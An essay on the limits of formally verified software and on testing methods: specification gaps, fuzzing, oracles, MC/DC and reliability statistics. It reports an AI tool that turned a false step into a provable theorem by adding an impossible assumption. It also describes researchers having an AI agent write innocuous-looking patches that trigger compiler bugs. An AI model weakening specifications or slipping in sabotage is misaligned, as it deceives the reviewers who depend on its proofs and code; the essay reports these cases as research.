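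The specifications in the Anthropic and Theorem project came from fuzz harnesses, so they omit whatever the harnesses omit. Lim and colleagues invented a library that passed a proof against such a specification but failed on a second read. They also found that, across 29 real libraries, the harnesses call an average of 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figure is 6.5%.

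To build their wider harnesses, Lim and colleagues had AI agents extract the rules of legal use from each library's code and documentation, 234 ordering rules in all. Without such rules, a harness might read from a stream it has already closed and crash through no fault of the library. The wider harnesses call, on average, 89.3% of a library's functions. Nobody has yet proved that the libraries pass them. However, Lim and colleagues found new bugs (they do not say how many) when they used the harnesses for ordinary fuzzing, so the complaint is more than hypothetical.

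### Specifications that are wrong or empty

Chapar came with a small example program in which one user uploads a photo and then a post about it. Anyone who sees the post should also see the photo. The programmer meant to assert that the photo was there, but mistakenly asserted that the post was there, in code that runs only if the post is there. The assertion could never fail, so Chapar's checker would have approved the program whether or not the photo arrived.

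In February 2026, two companies disagreed over what verification had established about libcrux, a cryptographic library made by one of them, Cryspen. The other, a security consultancy called Symbolic Software, objected in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) to Cryspen's claim that the library offered "the highest level of assurance", and reported several bugs. Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Bhargavan pointed to nine years of experience with an older library, HACL*, which consists of 135,000 lines generated from proved code and 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code. Users mostly found bugs in the connecting code, but twice the specification itself had been wrong.

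Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* appeared the same day and listed three mistakes. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. One of these two concerned rounding. To divide by N and round to the nearest whole number, a program can add half of N, divide, and drop the fraction. ML-KEM compresses numbers by dividing by 3,329, so the constant to add is 1,664. It decompresses them by dividing by 2^d, so the constant should be half of 2^d. The specification used 1,664 both times, so with d = 1 it decompressed 0 to 832 instead of 0. The third mistake was a lemma stating that numbers as large as 4,095 fit into a single binary digit.

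The running code was right in all three places. Anyone who had really tried to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and presumably found the error. But the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, in the lemma's case because it skipped slow modules by default. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that turned on the full check. This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that every change requires re-verifying all the code.

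Neither company is neutral, since both sell security work and Cryspen had by then blocked its critic's account, but the code and build settings are public. These three findings don't contradict Bhargavan's claim about the verified code, but only because the mistakes were in the specification and the proofs, and nobody had finished verifying the code they concerned. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which the consultancy first released with its original findings and later expanded, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal, which fits Bhargavan's account of where bugs appear. Kobeissi found the same kinds of gap in Amazon's verified cryptography, but the two projects differed considerably in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran those proofs routinely.

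An AI model that writes the theorem as well as the proof can also go wrong by changing a hard statement into an easy one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which researchers asked an AI tool to translate a deliberately false step into Lean. The step was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", when the right answer is 9 × 5, or 45. The tool declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem. In another study the paper cites, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, which gives them a reason to stress the need for experts, but the example is easy to check by hand.

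Lean's kernel accepts such a proof, but a tool called comparator catches one version of the problem. A person writes the theorem, and the tool rejects any proof that proves a different statement or relies on extra assumptions. That doesn't help if an AI model wrote the original theorem. A reviewer can then ask for an example that satisfies the assumptions. If the theorem assumes that 3^x = 5 for a whole number x, there isn't one. AI reviewers are less dependable. They missed a quarter of the failures in specifications that language models had written, according to one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite.

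One can also break the program deliberately and see whether the proof fails, as Google DeepMind did with two old bugs in Signal. Fonseca and colleagues automated this with a tool that disabled random pieces of IronFleet. Depending on the function they chose, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts to find a change that turned off the handling of duplicates and still passed verification. They also tested the specification without changing the program. They combined it with the specification of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. A complete specification would have ruled this out, so something had to be missing.

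### Models that differ from the real machine

Every proof about a program concerns a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found arose because the surroundings did not behave as the proof assumed. Verdi's server relied on each request arriving in one piece, and it crashed when the network delivered only part of one. Chapar relied on the network neither losing nor repeating messages, but used a network protocol that allows both. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data, so a user could see the reply to a request but not the request itself.

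Another crash happened in code generated from the proof. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries ran out of stack memory. The function was correct, but the model used in the proof had no limit on memory.

Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in CompCert. On PowerPC processors, some instructions have only 16 bits for a memory offset, which allows values down to −32,768. CompCert's model of the processor omitted this limit, and the compiler produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary, rejected it, so the mistake never reached a running program.

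When a language model reads a program and writes a specification of it for a proof tool, nothing guarantees that the two match. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to specify the agreement protocol of etcd, a database that coordinates servers. Claude's specification closely followed the published description of the textbook protocol and passed every check, but it reflected little of etcd's actual code. Across leading language models in that study, the specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real code.

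A mechanical translator is safer because its builders can prove it correct, or at least fix a mistake once for all programs, but it still needs checking. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, reports several kinds of discrepancy between Rust programs and the models that hax, the translator used for libcrux, makes of them. If a model can run, an easier check is to feed the same random inputs to the model and the program and compare the outputs. This proves nothing about untested inputs, but it would probably have exposed the rounding error in ML-KEM's specification on the first input.

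### Faults in the trusted base

The memory fault in Lean's runtime was nearly the same as the pump's. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, calculating the sum in 64-bit arithmetic. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the program reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read an enormous amount of data into them. A 156-byte archive was enough to trigger this, and according to kirancodes.me every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had the fault. The theorems about lean-zip were still true because they concern mathematical functions, which don't involve memory.

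The worst bug that Fonseca and colleagues found was in IronFleet's build tool. The tool ran the verifier on each file but checked only the first line of the output, which gave the number of errors. If the underlying solver crashed, the crash was reported on a later line. The downloadable version of IronFleet also combined a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, so the solver crashed every time it started. As a result, the tool accepted and built every program, including programs with false assertions. Simple sanity checks that run the tool on programs that should fail can expose this kind of bug.

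The compiler is the largest part of the trusted base for most proofs about source code. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, measured the risk from compiler bugs on SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular compiled program ran and gave a certain output. Of the 88 known bugs they collected that make compilers produce wrong code from Rust, 48 led to a wrong output for which SP1 would have produced valid evidence.

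These compiler bugs seldom affected existing programs. Tan and colleagues compiled 13 programs with faulty and repaired compilers, producing 552 pairs of compiled programs. In 447 pairs the two versions were identical to the last byte, and in the rest they had the same code or behaved the same on every input tried. The researchers then asked an AI agent to trigger the bugs with patches that looked like ordinary optimisations. The agent succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, for about $40 per project. Most of these patches made the program fail on a valid input, but four led to wrong outputs. Neither a careful reviewer nor a proof about the source code would have stopped the patches, because the source code was correct. Proofs about the compiled program, like those of Anthropic and DeepMind, don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they still depend on the model of the processor.

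### No method certifies every safe program

Engineers can narrow all of these gaps with more work, but they cannot build a checker that handles every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that any property of what programs compute, rather than how their code is written, is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it.

No algorithm can determine for every possible pump whether it is safe. For any program M, one can build a pump that first runs M and then, if M finishes, delivers a fatal dose. This pump is safe exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that could classify every pump as safe or unsafe could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

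*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines whether every safe program can be certified, meaning that there is a finite piece of evidence for its safety that a machine can check. This requires less than a verdict on every program. An unsafe program can always be shown to be unsafe by stating the number of steps after which it does harm and running it that long. But no system of evidence covers all safe programs without also certifying an unsafe one. Consider a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and does something forbidden if it finds one. A certificate would make this program unsafe, so a system that never certifies an unsafe program cannot certify it. The search therefore never succeeds, the program never does anything forbidden, and it is safe without a certificate.

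That program is contrived, but others look ordinary. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and misbehaves if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

The question is decidable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so a checker can run it until a state repeats. But Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that is always right needs on the order of 2^m steps for some programs, and m is 8,192 for a single kilobyte of memory.

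*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a further limit that doesn't follow from its theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan considers records of what an AI system did and proves that, for large enough n, no sound proof system can show that a particular record "complies with the policy and has complexity above n". This is true only because of the part about complexity, since Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that such a system cannot prove very high complexity for any particular string, compliant or not.

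Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity. But to certify a record, a verifier doesn't have to prove anything about its complexity. If the policy is that the dose in the record is at most 100,000, the verifier only has to read one number, however long and irregular the rest of the record is. Hasan's own recommendation that each output carry a proof of its compliance also presupposes that such proofs exist.

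Rice's theorem and Pérez-Acle's results are true, but they concern the full set of possible programs, including those designed to defeat the checker. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle seldom arose. Engineers can also choose which programs they write. A regulator can refuse a pump whose safety depends on an unsolved problem such as Goldbach's conjecture, because nobody needs such a pump. A programmer who knows that a proof will be required can give every loop a fixed limit and reserve all memory in advance, which removes many of the hard questions. A regulator who insists on a proof will reject some safe programs, but this does no harm as long as, in Pérez-Acle's terms, the regulator can still admit every program it must admit.

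### Whether "formally verified" is a useful label

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead state which properties they have proved, and of what. Anyone can check a bug report by reproducing the bug, but checking a claim of verification requires judging definitions and models that only specialists understand. Specialists did this for seL4 and CompCert over many years, and the developers' reputations depended on the result. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, and nobody is reviewing it at that rate. The label also suits some software badly. Correct behaviour is fairly clearly defined for a database, but no formula defines a good user interface, just as none defines a good car seat.

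The label "verified" does have a good record. Someone who chose CompCert in 2011 only because it was verified would have got the one compiler, among those Yang and colleagues tested, whose development version they could not catch producing wrong code. Bhargavan argues that proofs eliminate whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Keles, who is very optimistic about verification, would probably not object.

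But the record comes mostly from projects where experts worked on the specifications for years, and the same label could appear on a libcrux module whose proofs the build had skipped. Now that proofs are easy to produce, the label alone is poor evidence. An accurate label for the pump would be longer, stating that the program never starts a single infusion of more than 100,000 units, provided that the compiler and processor behave as modelled, and that nobody has proved anything about the motor. Cryspen seems to agree, at least in principle, since Bhargavan replied that the company had begun rewriting its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely.

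## How testing finds faults

Researchers found most of the gaps in verified software by running it. A test runs the real program on a real machine, compiler and operating system included, but only on the inputs that somebody tries. The tester has to choose those inputs and have a way to tell whether each result is right. The choice of inputs matters because many sensible sets of tests miss the fault in the pump's original 32-bit multiplication.

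### Tests from the requirements and the code

Testers usually start from the requirements. The pump must start infusions of up to 100,000 units and refuse larger ones, so a careful tester tries 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, which is exactly at the limit, and 11 × 9,091 = 100,001, which is just over it. These tests would catch the mistake if a programmer had typed "less than" instead of "at most", or 1,000,000 instead of 100,000. They miss the overflow because it occurs only with products above two billion, and nothing in the requirement would lead a tester to try those.

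Other tests come from the code. *Coverage* measures how much of a program, or of its input space, a set of tests has exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran at least once. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occurred, so full branch coverage requires every "if" to come out both true and false. The two boundary tests reach 100% on both, since one runs the line that starts the infusion and the other runs the line that refuses it. They still miss the fault, because the faulty multiplication gives the right answer in each test.

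Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a report on a project called Avahi in which automated tests ran 2,335 of 3,046 lines. Those tests could not have found any faults in the other 711 lines.

Decisions that combine several conditions need a stricter measure. Suppose the pump may start only if the dose is within the limit and the pump has power, either from a charged battery or from the wall:

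> dose within limit and (battery charged or plugged in)

Two tests are enough for branch coverage of a single decision. Aviation requires a stricter standard, *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), for its most critical software. In the strictest form of MC/DC, each condition needs a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and lead to different decisions. Three conditions take four tests instead of the eight needed to cover every combination, and ten conditions can take as few as eleven instead of 1,024.

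| Dose within limit | Battery charged | Plugged in | Correct decision | Decision without the brackets | MC/DC test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | start | start | 1 |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse | 2 |
| yes | no | no | refuse | refuse | 3 |
| yes | no | yes | start | start | 4 |
| yes | yes | yes | start | start | |
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse | |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | **start** | |
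| no | no | yes | refuse | **start** | |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the dose, tests 1 and 3 only in the battery, and tests 3 and 4 only in the plug. If the programmer had forgotten about wall power, tests 1 and 2 would still pass and cover every branch, but test 4 would fail.

If the programmer leaves out the brackets, a pump that is plugged in will start at any dose, because most languages evaluate "and" before "or". The same four tests give this program full MC/DC, and it passes all of them. The overdose happens only in the last two rows.

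### Combinations of settings

Running all eight rows would have caught the missing brackets, but the number of rows doubles with each added on/off condition. Combinatorial testing covers every combination of any two settings, or any three or four, rather than of all of them at once. A pump with ten on/off settings has 1,024 combinations, yet six well-chosen tests include all four combinations of every pair. Testing pairs would also have caught the missing brackets, because the failure needs only an excessive dose and a plugged-in pump, and any set of tests that covers all pairs includes a test with both.

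How far this works in general depends on how many factors must coincide for software to fail. Rick Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the American standards institute, counted them in real failure reports in a series of studies in the early 2000s. Of 109 medical-device recalls with enough detail to judge, 66% involved only one factor, 97% involved at most two, and none involved more than four. Failures in the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server tended to involve more factors. One or two accounted for 76% of the browser's failures and 70% of the server's, and a few failures in each needed six.

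These numbers come only from failures that somebody noticed. A failure that needs eight factors at once might not have happened to anyone yet, so the counts probably understate how many factors a failure can need. Pair tests also cover only the values the tester lists. The pump's overflow needs two factors, a large r and a large t, but a tester who lists 10, 100 and 1,000 for each will never trigger it. Adding 50,000 to both lists guarantees that one test fails.

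### Random inputs

A tester can also use random values. In property-based testing, described in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026), the tester states a property of the program that should always hold, such as that a physics simulation conserves momentum, and a tool checks it on random inputs. For the pump, the property is that whenever it starts an infusion, the true r × t is at most 100,000.

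Whether random tests find the fault depends on the range of the values. On an ordinary ward, r and t might never exceed 1,000. Their product is then at most a million, so even testing all 1,002,001 pairs would not reveal the fault. If r and t instead range uniformly from 0 to 2,147,483,647, nearly every true product is far above the limit, and about half the tests fail because the wrapped product is negative. The chance of missing the fault in ten tests is then around one in a thousand. Tests drawn from normal use are still the right ones for estimating how often the pump will fail on that ward.

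Someone has to think of the properties to test, and language models can now do some of this. Anthropic built an AI agent that reads a library's comments, documentation and function names, infers properties the code should have, and writes tests for them. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python libraries for numerical work.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Random values work badly when a fault lies behind a narrow entrance. Suppose the pump can load its settings from a file that must begin with the four letters PUMP. Each letter is one byte with 256 possible values, so a random file has one chance in about 4.3 billion of getting past the first check. Most modern fuzzers deal with this by using coverage as feedback:

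1. The tester compiles the program with extra code that records which branches each run takes.
2. The fuzzer takes an input from a small starting collection and alters it at random, for example by changing one byte.
3. It runs the program on the altered input and saves the input for the tester if the program crashes.
4. If the run took a branch that no earlier run had taken, the fuzzer adds the input to the collection. Otherwise it usually throws the input away.
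5. It picks another input from the collection and repeats the process, often thousands of times a second.

If the program compares the letters one at a time, a file that starts with P gets one branch further than the others, so the fuzzer keeps it and alters it again. Each change picks one of four positions and one of 256 values, so about one change in 1,024 supplies the next correct letter. The fuzzer therefore needs roughly 4,000 attempts for the whole word instead of billions. If the program compares all four letters in a single step, the fuzzer loses this advantage, because a file with three correct letters gets no further than one with none.

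Branch coverage doesn't guide a fuzzer toward the pump's overflow. One accepted infusion and one refused infusion cover every branch of the check, and a product that wraps around follows one of those same branches. The fuzzer can still easily hit this overflow by chance.

OSS-Fuzz, the Google service whose harnesses Anthropic turned into theorems, typically fuzzes each project for about ten minutes a day. Shirai and colleagues analysed 1.12 million of its sessions across 878 projects. Coverage kept rising over successive sessions, and sessions in which coverage changed, whether it rose or fell, were more likely to find bugs.

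The harness can itself be faulty. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, audited 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses and reported 53 defects, of which maintainers have confirmed 45. Repairing the harnesses exposed two library bugs. One had been in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's web traffic, for more than 25 years. A faulty harness can also cause crashes itself, which wastes maintainers' time. Sheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 94% of the crash reports from automatically generated harnesses were false alarms.

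### Deciding whether a result is right

When the pump accepts 50,000 × 50,000, the program keeps running and gives no sign of an error. A tester therefore needs an *oracle*, which is a means of deciding whether a test's result is correct. A nurse with a calculator could check the results of ten tests, but checking ten million this way would be impractical.

The simplest oracle is a crash, since hardly any program is supposed to crash. Testers can catch more faults this way with sanitizers, which are checks the compiler inserts to stop the program when it does something no correct program should do, such as reading memory it has already released. A sanitizer for integer overflow would stop the pump's program when it multiplied 50,000 by 50,000, without any information about safe doses.

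Differential testing compares two programs that should give the same answer. Yang and colleagues did this with C compilers, and a single project can do it by writing a second version that is slow but simple. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) tried this on a text-search library for the Rust language, looking for a bug that another programmer's fuzzer had missed. When searching "zabb" for either "b" or any character followed by "abb", the library reported only the final "b", although the whole text matches. The original fuzzer had no oracle that could detect such a mistake. matklad wrote a small fuzzer that had one, and it found a different bug first and then this one. matklad admits that knowing what to look for makes the experiment weak evidence, but did not expect the other bug.

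matklad also recommends that when a bug escapes a fuzzer, programmers should improve the fuzzer until it finds that bug and related ones, and only then fix the program. Differential testing has a blind spot, though. If the pump's second version also multiplies in 32 bits, the two versions will agree on every overdose.

Some programs have no single correct output to test against. Graphics processors may round numbers differently, so the same drawing program can correctly produce slightly different images on two phones. Donaldson therefore used metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs give outputs that are related in the expected way. Donaldson's tool, GraphicsFuzz, rewrites a drawing program in ways that shouldn't affect the picture and runs both versions on the same device. A large difference between the images points to a bug in the device's compiler. GraphicsFuzz found bugs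 in every combination of graphics processor and driver that Donaldson's group tested. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs.

Database testers use a similar trick. In a given numeric column, each row of a table has a value above 5, a value not above 5, or no value. Three queries that each select one of these groups must together return the whole table. If they don't, the database software has a bug, and testers can detect it without knowing what the table contains.

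A useful relation for the pump is that raising r or t must never make it accept a combination it would otherwise refuse. The pump breaks this relation by refusing 46,340 × 46,340 and accepting 46,341 × 46,341, and a tester can see this without knowing that the limit is 100,000. A weaker relation, that swapping r and t makes no difference, would not reveal the fault because wrapped multiplication gives the same answer in either order. Donaldson describes such relations as partial specifications, and like any specification they can leave out the property that matters.

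### Bugs that cause no crash

*Logic bugs* break a program's implicit rules, usually without crashing it, so crash detection, the easiest oracle to use, usually misses them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find them. In code review, an AI agent reads the source and looks for mistakes. In an informal proof, it tries to argue that the code obeys a rule, and any step that doesn't work points to a possible bug. In symbolic execution, a tool treats the inputs as unknowns and has a solver search for values that lead to a violation. The fourth method was fuzzing, with the language model writing the checks.

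Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports a test of how well the model Mythos 5 found logic bugs using different methods. The test used 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in four projects, including the database SQLite and the compression library zstd. The model had three attempts at each bug with each method. When the researchers told it which rule the code broke, it found all 21 bugs with informal proofs, 20 with code review, 13 with symbolic execution and one with fuzzing. Without that hint, it found 11 with code review and eight with informal proofs.

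The hint largely solves the oracle problem, so the drop from 21 to eight roughly indicates how much of the difficulty lies in knowing what the program should do. Category Labs, the company behind the Monad blockchain, saw a similar effect on a smaller scale. The model Claude Opus 4.8 failed in repeated trials to find a certain bug in the company's code, but found it when the company supplied a formal specification and asked for a counterexample.

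Fuzzing succeeded only once, but the test set probably put it at a disadvantage. People had fuzzed several of these projects for years, so any logic bugs that fuzzing finds easily may already have been fixed. The set is also small, and newer models may have memorized some of the old bugs. This could partly explain why Mythos 5.2 found 15 bugs without hints, while Sonnet 4.5 found one.

Previously unknown bugs are better evidence that a method finds faults. Informal proofs revealed more than a hundred in the Linux component that checks small programs, called eBPF programs, before the kernel runs them. They also revealed several dozen in the Rust compiler, which is supposed to reject any ordinary program that could use released memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one five-line program had been able to pass that check since April 2019. Rust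 experts confirmed the bug before Anthropic's researcher filed it.

### The rising cost of the next fault

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that twice as many machines running the same fuzzer find the same faults in half the time, but that finding each additional fault in the original time requires multiplying the number of machines again.

In a simple model, one random input in 1,000 activates the first fault in a program, one in 2,000 activates the second, one in 4,000 the third, and so on. A million inputs will probably reveal about ten faults, because one input in 512,000 activates the tenth. Two million inputs will probably reveal one more, and four million another. Adding a second machine halves the time needed to run the first million inputs, but running both machines for the original time will probably reveal only one more fault.

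Böhme and Falk tested nearly 300 programs with two popular fuzzers, using more than four years of processor time. The number of extra vulnerabilities found rose almost exactly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of machines. They simulated larger fleets by dividing the recorded times by 2, 4, 8 and so on. This assumes that extra machines share their discoveries instantly, so a real fleet would need more machines to find as many vulnerabilities.

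They illustrate the law with a hypothetical in which Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it finds nothing new for a month. It then fuzzes on 2.5 million machines for a month, finding and fixing five critical bugs. An attacker with the same fuzzer who wanted to find another five in a month would need 250 million machines or more.

The law applies to one fuzzer used in one way, and a different method can find faults that the fuzzer would almost never reach. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, in projects that had been fuzzed for millions of hours. It did so by reading the code, for instance by using past fixes to find similar mistakes that nobody had corrected.

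Comparing the results of two different searches also gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain. Category Labs describes a method that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. If one search finds 30 faults and an independent one finds 20, six of which the first also found, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 6, or 100. The two searches found 44 different faults between them, so an estimated 56 remain. Category Labs points out that real searches are seldom independent. If both tend to find the easy faults, they overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate is too low.

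Some of the remaining faults may not matter, depending on what the software is used for. Keles filed more than 500 bug reports in one month and began to wonder how important the bugs could be if billions of users had never run into them. That doubt is reasonable for a photo editor, but not for a pump that gives a fatal dose on one rare pair of settings. Rare faults also matter in software that may be attacked, because attackers look for rare inputs on purpose.

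### When tests can show that no fault remains

Testing can show that a program has no bugs if it has so few inputs that a tester can try them all. Such programs are an exception to Dijkstra's remark that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence."

If the pump's keypad allowed only three digits for each setting, there would be a million pairs of settings, and a computer could test every one in under a second. If the program keeps no memory of earlier inputs and always does the same thing with the same input, passing every test would show that the check is correct, provided the oracle is right for every pair. Such a test also covers the compiler and the processor, which a proof about the source code doesn't. A function of one 32-bit number can also be tested on every input, which takes about four seconds at a billion tests per second. With two 32-bit numbers,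 it would take the 585 years calculated earlier.

For larger programs, a proof can cover far more inputs than any test. But as Regehr argues, it can replace testing only if none of the gaps described earlier remain, and that is hard to achieve. An engineer who runs the pump with its proved software into a measuring cylinder checks for several of these gaps at once, and would soon notice if the motor delivered two units per turn instead of one.

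Proof tools also need testing. Donaldson reports that researchers found fifty bugs in Frama-C, an analyser for C programs, by running it on randomly generated programs, but isn't fully convinced that bugs in such tools pose much danger in practice. The most worrying bug would be one that makes a tool approve a false claim. Testing for this is hard because the tester needs a supply of false claims. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii describe a way to make them for Alive2, which checks whether a compiler's optimisation has preserved a function's meaning. They generate a random function, change it slightly, run both versions, and keep only the pairs that give different results. If Alive2 then accepts the changed version as a faithful replacement, either it has missed a real difference or the compiler used to prepare the pair has a bug.

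## How much a record without failures can prove

A hospital whose infusion pumps have run for 10,000 hours without an overdose has some reason to trust them, even if nobody there has seen the code or a proof that it is correct. A clean record shows how a program behaves in ordinary use, whereas most of the tests described above try to break it. A short calculation gives the most that anyone can conclude from such a record.

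### The rule of three

If a program fails at random at an average rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). When λ is 3/n, this chance is e^(−3), or just under 5%, and it is lower for higher rates. A record of n hours without a failure therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. This means that a program with a failure rate of 3/n or higher would run for n hours without failing less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that this program's rate is below 3/n.

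For the hospital, n is 10,000, so the bound is 3 failures in 10,000 hours. At that rate, a ward running twenty pumps day and night would have an overdose about once a week.

A common target for civil aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the target would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over thirty years. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets the target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

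In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was ten times as strict, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They found that a tester running one copy of the system should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the expected wait was 114 years, and they thought that few projects could afford more than ten copies.

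Some programs avoid this problem because a tester can feed them inputs much faster than they arrive in service. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's wait shrinks to 1.32 years. With one input a month, it shrinks to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight-control software, which already handles ten or more inputs every second. But a computer could run the pump's dose check a million times a second, so the 3 billion tests needed to show a failure rate below one in a billion infusions would take 50 minutes, provided there was an oracle to check the results.

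Statistical testing also works well for modest reliability targets. Rushby puts the practical limit at about one failure in 10,000 demands, which takes 30,000 tests without a failure to establish, and notes that engineers have assessed a nuclear reactor's protection system this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that where such measurement is possible, people who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

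### Starting from ignorance

A hospital would probably rather know the chance that its pump will work next month than a confidence bound on its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this kind of chance for an observer who initially knows nothing about the failure rate and so treats every value as equally likely.

After t hours without a failure, the observer gives each rate λ a weight of e^(−λt), the chance that a program with that rate would have lasted t hours. Adding up the weights over all rates gives the area under the curve, which is 1/t. A program with rate λ lasts 2t hours with probability e^(−2λt), and the area under that curve is 1/(2t). The chance of surviving another t hours, given that the program has survived the first t, is the second area divided by the first:

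> (1/(2t)) ÷ (1/t) = 1/2

As far as this observer can tell, a pump that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year and a one in eleven chance of running for ten more. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure has to watch for a billion hours first without seeing a failure.

The only way around this limit is to start with some confidence in the software. But Littlewood and Strigini show that if the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours, the observer must essentially believe that the software meets the requirement before the test begins.

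A developer's track record provides only limited support for that belief. If a company's methods have worked on all n of its past projects, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that they will work on the next one. After ten successes that is 11/12, so there is still about an 8% chance that the new program will fall short. This estimate also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

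### What the bound assumes

The record has to come from the right *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. A clean record for the original 32-bit pump on a ward where nurses enter only small settings would be no evidence that it is safe on a ward where they enter 50,000. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for using reliability measured in one setting to predict reliability in another.

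The calculation also assumes that a failure is equally likely in any hour, regardless of what came before. A pump might have a counter that overflows after 500 hours of continuous running and makes it fail. If a manufacturer runs 1,000 of these pumps for 100 hours each, it collects 100,000 hours without a failure, and the rule of three gives a failure rate below 3 in 100,000 per hour. But every pump left running will fail at 500 hours, which none of the tests reached.

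Finally, the software must stay the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Without a good argument that a change did no harm, the count of failure-free hours restarts from zero. Some statistical models take earlier repairs into account, but Butler and Finelli found that they do not reduce the testing time nearly enough for targets this strict.

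### Several versions of the same program

No one can test a program for 340,000 years, so an engineer might try to combine several less reliable ones. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. Take three versions that each fail on one input in a million. If they fail independently, any two fail together on one input in a trillion. There are three pairs, so the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then confirm the one-in-a-million failure rate for each version and calculate the rate for the whole system.

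*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the same Pascal program without discussing it with each other. The program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared all 241 yes-or-no results for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

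Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

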